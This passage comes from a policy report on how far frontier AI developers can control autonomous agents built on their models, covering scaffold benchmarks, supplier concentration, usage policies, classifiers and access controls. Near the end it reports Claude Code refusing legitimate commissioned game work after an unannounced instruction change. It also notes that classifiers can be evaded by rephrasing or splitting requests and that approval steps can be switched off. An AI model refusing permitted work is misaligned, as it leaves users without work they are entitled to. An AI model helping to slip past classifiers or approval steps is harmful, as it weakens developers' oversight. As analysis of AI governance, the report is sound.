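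Davidson and colleagues made the best early case for the power of outsiders. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts and scaffolds, and compared them by how much more training computation the developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with *C′* performs without it, the gain is *C′/C*.

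Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. One scaffold, LATS, had the model explore many possible solutions, test them and reflect on its failures. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat the newer GPT-4 with simple prompting, which Davidson and colleagues counted as equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per answer.

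Davidson and colleagues concluded that many more people could advance frontier capabilities than could afford to train a frontier model. They suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protections before a model reached a dangerous level, because others might later improve it. They ran no experiments themselves and had little confidence in any single estimate. But their review also showed that many of the techniques worked only once models were large enough, so a scaffold may add little to a weak model.

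Later figures suggest that the advantage of a better scaffold has shrunk, at least for code. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores for the same models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of problems, depending on its scaffold. For the later Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Within one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. The narrower range may be partly due to limited data, because the survey lists only three scaffolds for the newer models and different teams ran the tests.

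Other comparisons still show large gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. It also cites a leaderboard on which one model's score moved by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. Some gaps of that size come from faults in the set-up. In a study that Liu and Han describe, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

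Chance accounts for some of the rest. Liu and Han point out that ten identical runs of one model in one scaffold can differ by up to 6 points, while most published comparisons use a single run. They therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source OpenCode), repeated runs with nothing changed, and counted how many of the 45 hard problems switched between solved and unsolved.

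In the median case, changing the scaffold changed the outcome on 13% of problems, the same share as rerunning an identical set-up, while changing the model changed the outcome on 26%. Averaged over all seven models, no scaffold was reliably better than another. The weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved between 10 and 15 problems whichever scaffold it used, and Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38.

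The exceptions depended on the combination of scaffold and model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of 445 problems, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a long reply was cut off. But it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with another.

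Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reached a similar result with a different design. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each varied by less than 2 points between scaffolds, while Inkling's varied by 7.5. They also estimated how much of the variation in success came from each source. The table shows their estimates beside Liu and Han's, along with the results Liu and Han report for *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark.

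| Comparison | What it measures | Changing the scaffold | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Hard problems whose outcome changed | 13%, the same as a repeat run | 26% |
| Dan and colleagues | Share of variation in success | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Gap between best and worst | 4.9 points across five scaffolds | 16.8 points across twelve models |

The model's share in the second row looks small because the three models were fairly close in ability. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation, and chance differences between runs explained 65%.

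The most careful evidence in the other direction comes from Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA is a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. Starace published predictions in advance, then gave five models three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a two-stage design that wrote a plan and then carried it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, and GPT-5.5's by 6. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Claude model gained the most from it on those questions.

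That result is weaker than it looks. The 28-point gap leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied thinking that the models would normally do themselves. Liu and Han saw a hint of this with Qwen3.6. Turning off its reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, while its scores in the two fuller scaffolds rose slightly.

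Even so, Starace's study is a reason not to assume the coding results hold for every kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, though the lower figure is very uncertain. Developers have had years of software tests to train on, so a scaffold may still matter more for work that is harder to score automatically.

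### What an outsider can add now

For ordinary software work on a strong model, a better scaffold now adds a few percentage points at most, and often the gain is no larger than the variation between repeat runs. Even a team that works on its scaffold full-time may gain little. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold with the same model and found no significant improvement, while its token use nearly doubled. On this evidence, developers' own agent products don't have much of an advantage either. Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds on Liu and Han's larger set, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

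Outsiders can do more when the model has a limit they can work around. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time and compared two versions of one scaffold. The first kept the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The first version solved 43 of 169 problems, and the second solved 72. The gain is large, but many current models can read far more text at once, and Dan and colleagues gave theirs a million tokens.

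Knowledge of a particular job can also help. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, asked coding agents to choose training data for another AI model. On their own, the agents roughly matched published methods, but spent most of their attempts on small adjustments to one idea. Giving them suggestions and research papers didn't change this. They explored new approaches only when the scaffold required them to cite an earlier method, implement it and adapt it in each round. One agent then beat the published methods using a tenth as much data. Experts in insurance claims or laboratory work could presumably write similar procedures for their own fields.

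An outsider can also pay for more attempts. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a reliable test can tell when it has failed, at least one of three independent tries will succeed 99% of the time. Software often comes with such tests. A shop has no such test for whether a refund was fair, and an agent that has already paid the money can't simply try again.

None of these methods turns a weak model into a strong one. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.6 solved 15 of the 45 hard problems with the best scaffold, fewer than half as many as Opus 5.5 solved with the worst. Premise 1 is therefore right that the ability to work unsupervised comes mainly from the model, and builders who can't get a capable model can't make up for it with software.

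It is less clear that the model has to be among the very best. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Claude Code, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent. For a single task with a person checking the result, the difference hardly matters. But if an agent had to complete twenty such tasks in a row unchecked, and its failures were independent, Opus 5 would finish all twenty about 89% of the time and Kimi K3 about 60%. On the 51 hardest tasks, the two models solved 98.0% and 88.2%. Using a frontier model matters most for long, difficult work without supervision, which is also where an agent could do the most good or harm. Premise 1 holds for that work but fails for much of the shorter, routine work that businesses might hand to agents.

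Scaffold builders have lost much of their influence over how capable an agent is, but they still control its permissions. In 2023, AutoGPT users could remove the approval step by changing one setting to turn on continuous mode, but the program usually stalled, and OpenAI still billed them for using its model. An equally small change can remove the approval step from an agent that runs on a far better model, as users of OpenClaw, a later agent built by a hobbyist, found. With a model that solves 37 of 45 hard software problems in a hundred-line scaffold, an agent without that step can work for hours.

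## Few models, many agent builders: how concentrated the supply of agents is

Agents need a strong model to do long, difficult work without supervision. Premise 2 is that only a few companies can supply one. The evidence mostly supports this, but many more companies decide how freely the agents built on those models may act.

### Thirty agents and the models behind them

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates that the researchers found with AI research tools. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from the legal name of its maker to how a user can stop it. They relied on public information, mostly documentation and websites, and did not test how the agents behave. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

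Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages. The other 13 are enterprise products, mostly platforms businesses use to build agents that automate their work.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their agents on their own models. Nearly everyone else relies on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The AI Agent Index website lists 30 agents made by 22 companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of them, and companies incorporated in China make five. The remaining 15 come from 14 companies, most of which buy their models from firms that also sell competing agents.

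Nine of the 30 products, all for enterprises, let users choose among models from different providers. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building sales and marketing agents, chooses the model for users, and only from OpenAI's models.

Staufer and colleagues also rated each product on Feng's five levels of autonomy, which range from the user as operator (level 1) to the user as observer (level 5). Chat assistants mostly work at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out a set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents run at levels 4 to 5. Once a user gives Perplexity's Comet browser a task, it works through to the end with little chance for the user to intervene.

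An enterprise agent's autonomy level changes between design and deployment. While an employee is setting up the agent's triggers and actions, the software only assists, at level 1 or 2. After the business deploys the agent, it often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting when an email arrives or a database entry changes, with nobody involved in the task. These ratings describe what a product allows according to its documentation, not how customers run it.

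Developers have published safety evaluations of both the agent and its model for only four products in the AI Agent Index: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Somebody who buys an agent from another company usually has to rely on tests of the model alone, which don't cover the tools and permissions the agent's maker added.

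Staufer and colleagues conclude that "no single entity bears clear responsibility" for an agent like HubSpot's Breeze, which uses an OpenAI model. HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will find for Breeze, and the customers can't inspect OpenAI's model. HubSpot requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but a customer can set an agent to start automatically and work in the background without approval.

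### What the selection rules leave out

To qualify for the Index, an agent had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skill. It also had to attract wide interest (at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars) or come from a company that was worth $1 billion or had a recognised role in AI safety efforts.

These rules leave out all private agents, including those that frontier developers use internally. A shop's refund agent wouldn't appear, though the platform the shop built it on might. The rules also leave out agents for a single field, such as law or coding, so GitHub Copilot isn't among the 30. Claude Code is, because people can use it for general tasks. Agents must also work off the shelf, which rules out frameworks for programmers. AutoGPT, popular with hobbyists in 2023, was a candidate but wasn't included, and OpenClaw became famous only after the cut-off date.

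Most of these omissions concern small or custom builders, so the Index understates how many people make decisions about autonomy. It may also overstate dependence on the three big model families, because a programmer who writes a private agent can connect it to almost any model. The Index counts ChatGPT and a little-known workflow tool once each, regardless of use, so measuring how much each developer supplies requires market data.

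### How to measure concentration

Economists and competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. If four developers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in this example. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the 2023 US merger guidelines set 1,800 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

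The best-known spending figures come from investors. Menlo Ventures (2026), which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic received 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The estimates draw on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026, according to the Chinese reporter Yue Chupeng (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

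Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at very large companies. The executives expected 53% of their model spending in 2026 to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

Akimitsu instead counted the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. On 20 July 2026, every provider had less than a fifth of the total.

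| Source | What it measures | Largest shares | Index, at least | Equal firms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Enterprise API spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 | 3.6 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Enterprise API spending | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,067 | 2.5 |
| The Decoder, on Andreessen Horowitz's survey | Spending that executives expected in 2026 | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 3,457 | 2.9 |
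| Akimitsu, July 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter | Largest provider 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |

The index values are minimums because they leave out the small firms that the sources group together, but squaring a small share adds very little. In Menlo's 2026 figures, the missing 5% could add at most 25 points.

Each investor found its own company in the lead, which is a reason to be careful about who is ahead. They agree that supply is concentrated, with both scores far above 1,800. Payment data from Ramp, which handles spending for American businesses, also points to two leaders. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, was far behind at 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

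The OpenRouter score is much lower partly because a cheap token counts as much as an expensive one. Chinese developers, whose models are mostly cheap and open-weight, accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter. In Menlo's figures, open models accounted for 19% of enterprise use but only 4% of spending. OpenRouter also attracts people who want to switch between models, so its data probably make the market look less concentrated than it is.

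Whether token share or spending is the better measure depends on the agent. An unattended agent that pays refunds can do damage even if it runs on a cheap model, so token share is the better guide for routine work, and it doesn't support premise 2 very well. Spending is a better guide for difficult work, because customers pay for the strongest models there. Kharazian found that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in October. Concentration on OpenRouter also varied by task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that in 2025 a few commercial providers dominated programming, translation, and legal and health work.

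Akimitsu also calculated the index from the number of notable models each developer released. The score for 2025 was about 490, which suggests a crowded field. But Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones released 68, so about nine in ten came from two countries. Calculated by country, the score was above 5,500 in the first seven months of 2026, though that figure is based on only 23 models.

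### Many more companies make the decisions

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to map who supplies whom in AI. Their network has generally become more concentrated since 2023, even though it includes more companies. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that involve models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of those ties. They counted relationships instead of revenue and started their search from 36 large model providers, which makes those providers look more central. Still, the spending data fit the same pattern of a growing number of businesses depending on a small group of suppliers.

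Those businesses make their own decisions about autonomy. If each of the 30 agents in the Index counts once, the concentration index for the companies that make them is 667, equivalent to 15 equal-sized firms. The true figure must be far lower, since the selection rules leave out most small builders and many of the 13 enterprise products let customers make the decision. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve sensitive steps, such as checking out of an online shop. A HubSpot customer who runs an agent on OpenAI's models decides how much it may do alone, and can run it at level 5.

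Coding is the main exception. Menlo Ventures estimated that enterprises were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding products by September 2026, out of $77.3 billion on all AI applications. The frontier developers' own coding agents accounted for $24 billion of it, up from $1 billion a year earlier. For about 70% of that spending, the same company trains the model, writes the scaffold and chooses the default permissions. Users can still change the defaults, and Staufer and colleagues rated Claude Code's autonomy anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on the mode the user picks. In other fields the frontier developers have much less of the market. Established software companies receive 91% of spending on AI for IT departments and 68% for human resources.

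Customers are concentrated too. Kharazian found that 1% of the businesses using Ramp provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from that group. A developer could therefore look closely at the few accounts that provide most of this revenue, but it would miss most deployers, because the median business spends only about $16 per employee a month. A large account may also belong to a software company that serves thousands of small customers.

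### Why a refusal is weak when customers can switch

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index shows how much of the market one company's decision covers on the day it takes effect, but the later effect depends on whether customers can switch suppliers. Suppose Anthropic refused to serve agents that pay out money unattended, and its share of those agents matched its 55% share of API spending. The refusal would stop 55% of those agents if no customer could switch, and 11% if four out of five did. If OpenAI joined the refusal, the two companies would cover 86% of the agents, but only about 17% would stop if four out of five customers could still move to Google or another supplier.

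This is the weakest-link problem again, so a high index can give a misleading impression of control. A market in which one developer has 97% and three others have 1% each scores 9,412, but a refusal by the dominant firm would achieve little if even one of the other three had a good enough model and enough computing capacity to take over that firm's customers.

Many customers are already well placed to switch providers. In Ramp's data, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI from any provider, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% therefore paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid anyone. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. On the nine enterprise products in the Index that offer a choice of provider, a customer can switch by picking another model from a menu.

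However, some evidence suggests that teams rarely change providers. BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025) describes an earlier survey of 150 technical leaders, in which only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. But that may show only that most teams were content to stay, and a refusal would give them a reason to leave. Shares can also move quickly. Menlo estimates that Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, though enterprise spending on AI grew more than fivefold in that time, so much of the change probably came from new money going to other companies. On OpenRouter, spending on Google's models overtook spending on Anthropic's on 30 November 2026 for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

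Switching models also takes work that market shares don't measure. In the coding experiments, a few combinations of model and scaffold worked much worse than others, so a careful business would retest its agent before changing the model. This might take an afternoon for a shop that pays small refunds and months for a hospital. For an agent that does the hardest software work, there may be only two or three models worth testing. A single developer's refusal therefore has the most effect on the difficult, high-stakes agents for which premise 1 also holds.

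Staufer and colleagues point out that a choice of models may protect businesses from being locked in to one supplier and exposed to its price rises and outages. It also lets them leave a developer whose rules they find too strict. HubSpot's customers don't have that choice. If OpenAI stopped serving unattended Breeze agents, they would all lose those agents at once, until HubSpot signed up another supplier.

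## What developers can see and block through usage policies and API access

OpenAI could stop serving unattended Breeze agents only if it could tell them apart from Breeze agents that wait for an employee's approval. Premise 3 depends on that ability, because the premise is that frontier developers can see and block what others build on their models. Blocking is fairly easy, because every request to a closed model passes through its provider's servers. Seeing what others have built is harder, and how hard depends on the rule the developer wants to enforce. The three largest suppliers' rules are mostly about what an agent is for.

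### What the policies limit

Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it added new examples to its rules because Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the past year. But the clause on agents in its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, is short. It makes users responsible for keeping the agents they build or deploy, and everything those agents do through tools, within the rules that apply to everyone.

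Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists agents that would break the policy, such as ones that track people without consent, imitate real websites, flood servers with traffic or make unauthorised payments. All the examples concern what the agent is used for. An agent can work alone for a week on its owner's code without breaking the policy, but one that sends phishing emails breaks it even if a person approves every email.

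Anthropic requires human review of some decisions, whether or not an agent is involved. If Claude recommends something about an individual in one of eleven areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and insurance, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. Without review, Claude may carry out a decision that a person has already made or apply a fixed formula. Where the law allows, it may also approve an insurance claim in full without review, but it may not reduce or reject one. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 limited these requirements to output that reaches consumers, but the current text does not.

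Anthropic's rules for machines are looser. Hardware may act on Claude's output without approval, even where it could injure somebody, as long as a qualified person can watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits on things like the machine's speed and force.

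OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers decisions, transactions and submissions in areas from credit to critical infrastructure, but OpenAI doesn't define "high-stakes". It has a similar rule for its own ChatGPT agent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest and narrowest of the three. It requires human supervision only when an automated decision would materially harm someone's rights in a high-risk field, and it doesn't mention agents.

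The table applies a plain reading of the three policies to agents that act without anyone's approval.

| What the agent does alone | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $40 for a broken kettle | Allowed | Probably allowed, as the stakes are low | Allowed |
| Pays an insurance claim in full | Allowed where the law permits | Needs review if the stakes are high | Allowed |
| Rejects an insurance claim | Needs review by a qualified person | Needs review if the stakes are high | Needs supervision if the harm is material |
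| Steers a delivery robot among pedestrians | Allowed if a qualified person can watch and stop it | Unclear | No specific rule |
| Edits its owner's code for a week | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

None of the three companies sets a general limit on autonomy, such as a cap on how long an agent may run or how many actions it may take before someone checks. On Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, Anthropic's rule on decisions allows at most level 4 (the user as approver), but only for the step that affects the individual. The agent may do everything before and after that step on its own. The rule on machines allows level 5 (the user as observer).

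### What a request shows

Suppose a developer bans unattended refunds. In one shop, a clerk approves each refund before the software pays it. In another, the software pays without approval. In both shops, the software then sends the model the conversation so far, with a line confirming the payment. The developer receives identical requests, so it can't tell from them which shop is breaking the ban.

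A filter that works only from the text must treat a shop that issues refunds unattended the same as one where a clerk approves them. If it blocks 60% of the unattended refunds, it also blocks 60% of the approved ones. Training the filter better won't help, because the text is the same in both cases.

The developer might also see clues in the timing and pattern of approvals. Instant responses at all hours would suggest software, because a clerk takes a minute to respond and works set hours. A clerk also rejects some requests. If a real reviewer rejects 2% of proposed refunds, the chance of approving 200 in a row is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so such a run would suggest that nobody was reading the requests.

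Each clue has innocent explanations. Payment systems can be slow, some shops have night staff, and a good agent may rarely deserve a refusal. To count to 200, the developer would also have to connect the requests that belong to one agent, which Anthropic says it can't do reliably over its API. The clues can mislead in the other direction too. If a shop held all its refunds in a queue for the manager to check at closing time, the agent would still appear in the conversation to be paying customers on its own.

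A developer could ask deployers to attach proof of approval to each request. The deployer's own software would produce the proof, so it would help honest deployers show that they follow the rules but wouldn't expose dishonest ones.

A developer sees more when it also writes the scaffold. In Claude Code or ChatGPT agent, the developer's software displays the approval request and receives the answer, but the developer still can't see whether the user read what they approved.

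### Contracts, identity checks, filters and bans

A usage policy is part of a contract. It sets out what the developer expects of customers and entitles the developer to act on violations, but gives the developer no way to detect them. It probably influences a bank with a legal department more than an anonymous hobbyist. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and to users of other companies' products built on Claude, so its rules extend well beyond the accounts it can observe directly.

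The changelog in OpenAI's usage policies shows that the company reviewed customers' applications in 2022 and stopped making customers wait for approval that October. On 9 November 2022, it dropped the requirement to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations. Registration could have shown OpenAI whether a product had a step for human approval, which API requests don't show, but only if OpenAI had asked and the builder had answered truthfully. Today OpenAI requires prior approval for national security uses and for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for products that only use the models for their own features.

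Developers can check who a customer is and what it intends to do. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security professionals. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts them to approved uses, monitors them and requires legal attestations. It also wants this work to run in a workspace that carries no traffic from customer-facing products. This makes requests easier to interpret, because anything there that doesn't look like internal security work is suspicious.

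An identity check can't reveal what an individual employee does or whether anyone reviews the agent's actions. It is also less effective when approved customers build this access into products for others. OpenAI's earlier rules barred them from doing so. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI now allows it for companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, so it has to rely on them to choose their own customers carefully.

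Automatic classifiers are programs that check requests and replies for signs of forbidden use, fast enough to stop a reply before it reaches the customer. They are good at recognising topics, such as code for breaking into a server, but much worse at recognising permission, because a test attack on a bank looks the same whether or not the bank ordered it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety*, which is mainly about threats of violence, that automated systems may flag a concern without fully capturing intent.

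Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 customers are committing fraud, and a classifier flags 95 of them along with 1% of the honest customers. That 1% is 999 people, so fewer than one in eleven flagged accounts is fraudulent. This is one reason Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes human review alongside automated detection. People can also evade classifiers by describing a forbidden job innocently or splitting it into parts that look harmless separately.

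Rate limits and prices control how much customers use a model. Anthropic's sanctions include throttling, which slows a customer down without closing the account. Traffic is an unreliable sign of whether anyone is supervising the software. Heavy overnight traffic may come from unattended software or from a company with staff in three time zones, and an unattended agent that handles five refunds a day produces almost no traffic.

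Developers can't use prices to favour supervision either. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If an agent uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens to process a refund, the model costs 30 cents. A clerk who earns $18 an hour and spends two minutes approving the refund adds 60 cents. Doubling the model's price adds 30 cents whether or not a clerk approves the refund, so the unsupervised refund is still 60 cents cheaper. If the higher price drives any businesses away, it will be those that also pay a clerk. Anthropic can remove discounts more selectively than it can raise prices, and its policy bars services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

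A ban comes after somebody has noticed a violation, and by then the agent may already have paid out money. OpenAI may disable a violator's account, ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones, and it allows appeals. People can still return under another name or through somebody else's account, which is why Anthropic's policy forbids both. Bans are also imprecise when the account belongs to a software company. If one HubSpot customer misuses a Breeze agent, OpenAI could cut off HubSpot and all its customers, or ask HubSpot to deal with the one at fault. The second option is far more sensible, but it leaves enforcement to HubSpot.

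### Keeping hacking models for approved customers

A developer that withholds a model doesn't have to detect misuse by outsiders, because they can't send it requests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision not to release it generally "an unusual move". Anthropic created Project Glasswing to give launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model for defensive security work. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and later extended the programme to about 150 more.

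The public had to wait about two months for a model of that class. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 9 June, describes one underlying model released in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its filters passed requests on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which still affects many people when a model is widely used.

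OpenAI and Google have adopted similar arrangements. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after tests showed its hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. In November it gave a small group of approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model it says beats Astra at most hacking tasks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers had used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

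These cases are the best evidence for premise 3. The customers were few enough for developers to vet individually, so a developer could act as one of Kraakman's bouncers, admitting approved customers and turning away everybody else. The forbidden subject was also recognisable in the text of a request, so filters could do much of the blocking for other users. And the danger was serious enough to justify turning away thousands of honest users. None of these conditions holds for an agent that answers shop emails.

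Even with its hacking models, OpenAI controlled who could use them much more firmly than how autonomously they could run. From 1 September it required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys. In the same announcement, it "strongly" encouraged customers to switch its coding agent Codex from "full-access mode" to a mode that checks risky actions before they happen. It promoted the change through defaults and the design of its app but did not require it, so customers approved to use the hacking models could still let them act unchecked.

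Governments can also use developers' control over access to restrict models. According to the release history on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 for a time because of export controls, and restored it for a set of American organisations after the US government approved.

### Training the model to stop and ask

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse requests. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with advanced hacking requests, such as writing code to bypass a password check. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them with the usual filters on and 2.0% with the filters removed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, complied with 95%. On these requests, the model's own refusals did nearly all the blocking. The test measured only whether the models responded,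 so it doesn't show how well the refusals would hold up against somebody determined to get around them.

Training has an advantage over the other tools because it works without the developer identifying the customer or reading the request. It applies equally in Claude Code, in a hobbyist's script and on a cloud platform. A model trained to pause before an irreversible payment will tend to do so wherever a builder uses it, unless the builder instructs it otherwise.

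The model still has only the text in its conversation to rely on. If it requests approval for a refund, the "yes" it receives could come from a clerk or from code that replies "yes" to every question. Pausing is also least worthwhile where supervision is already good. If a shop's manager checks a queue of refunds at closing time, a model that stops to request approval for every refund interrupts the staff for no benefit.

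Developers can also train a model to stay within limits that someone else sets. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to keep its attacks within the scope researchers define. That should reduce the risk that an agent testing one company's servers also attacks another's. However, the model can't independently confirm that the researchers have permission to test what they list.

### The block on cloning games

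In late October 2026, Claude Code started refusing to help some users build games. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, followed the complaints on the public page where users report problems. One came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, whose clients commission custom computer adaptations of board wargames that they own. The owner noticed on about 27 October that Anthropic's servers were sending Claude Code an instruction to refuse work that reproduced games. Anthropic had not announced any change.

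A few days later, Anthropic employee Addy Osmani explained that the company had added two sentences to the standing instructions Claude Code sends to the Opus 5.5 model. They steer the model away from recreating somebody else's game, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids infringing intellectual property. Osmani said that work on original games should continue as before and that the company was still looking for the right balance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*.

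Anthropic used two sentences to change what Claude Code would do for paying customers around the world, who did not need to install new software. The sentences gave the model no information about who held the rights to a game. The owner of Conflict Simulations complained that a general rule against games "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work". Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy applied to every customer without exception. The owner appealed and asked for a way to verify professionals, much as security researchers can already apply for looser filters. One commenter argued that the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered copy unless the clients held the rights. Anthropic could settle that question only by looking at contracts, which never appear in a request.

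The instruction also worked unevenly. By the owner's account, Claude Code kept working on the projects after the instruction appeared, and began refusing only when the owner asked whether it affected those projects. It then refused in new sessions on the same code, possibly because notes saved with the project had recorded the earlier refusal. Anthropic's separate security filters caused trouble for other developers, flagging one's anti-cheat code and a security review of another's own game.

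Anthropic could use the same method to limit autonomy. A sentence telling Claude to check with the user before deleting files or spending money would apply to everyone using Claude Code within days, including people who have turned approvals off. It would also interrupt users who review the work later. Anyone could avoid it by calling the same model through the API from a scaffold with its own instructions.

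## OpenClaw: a hobbyist's agent and the companies whose models it ran on

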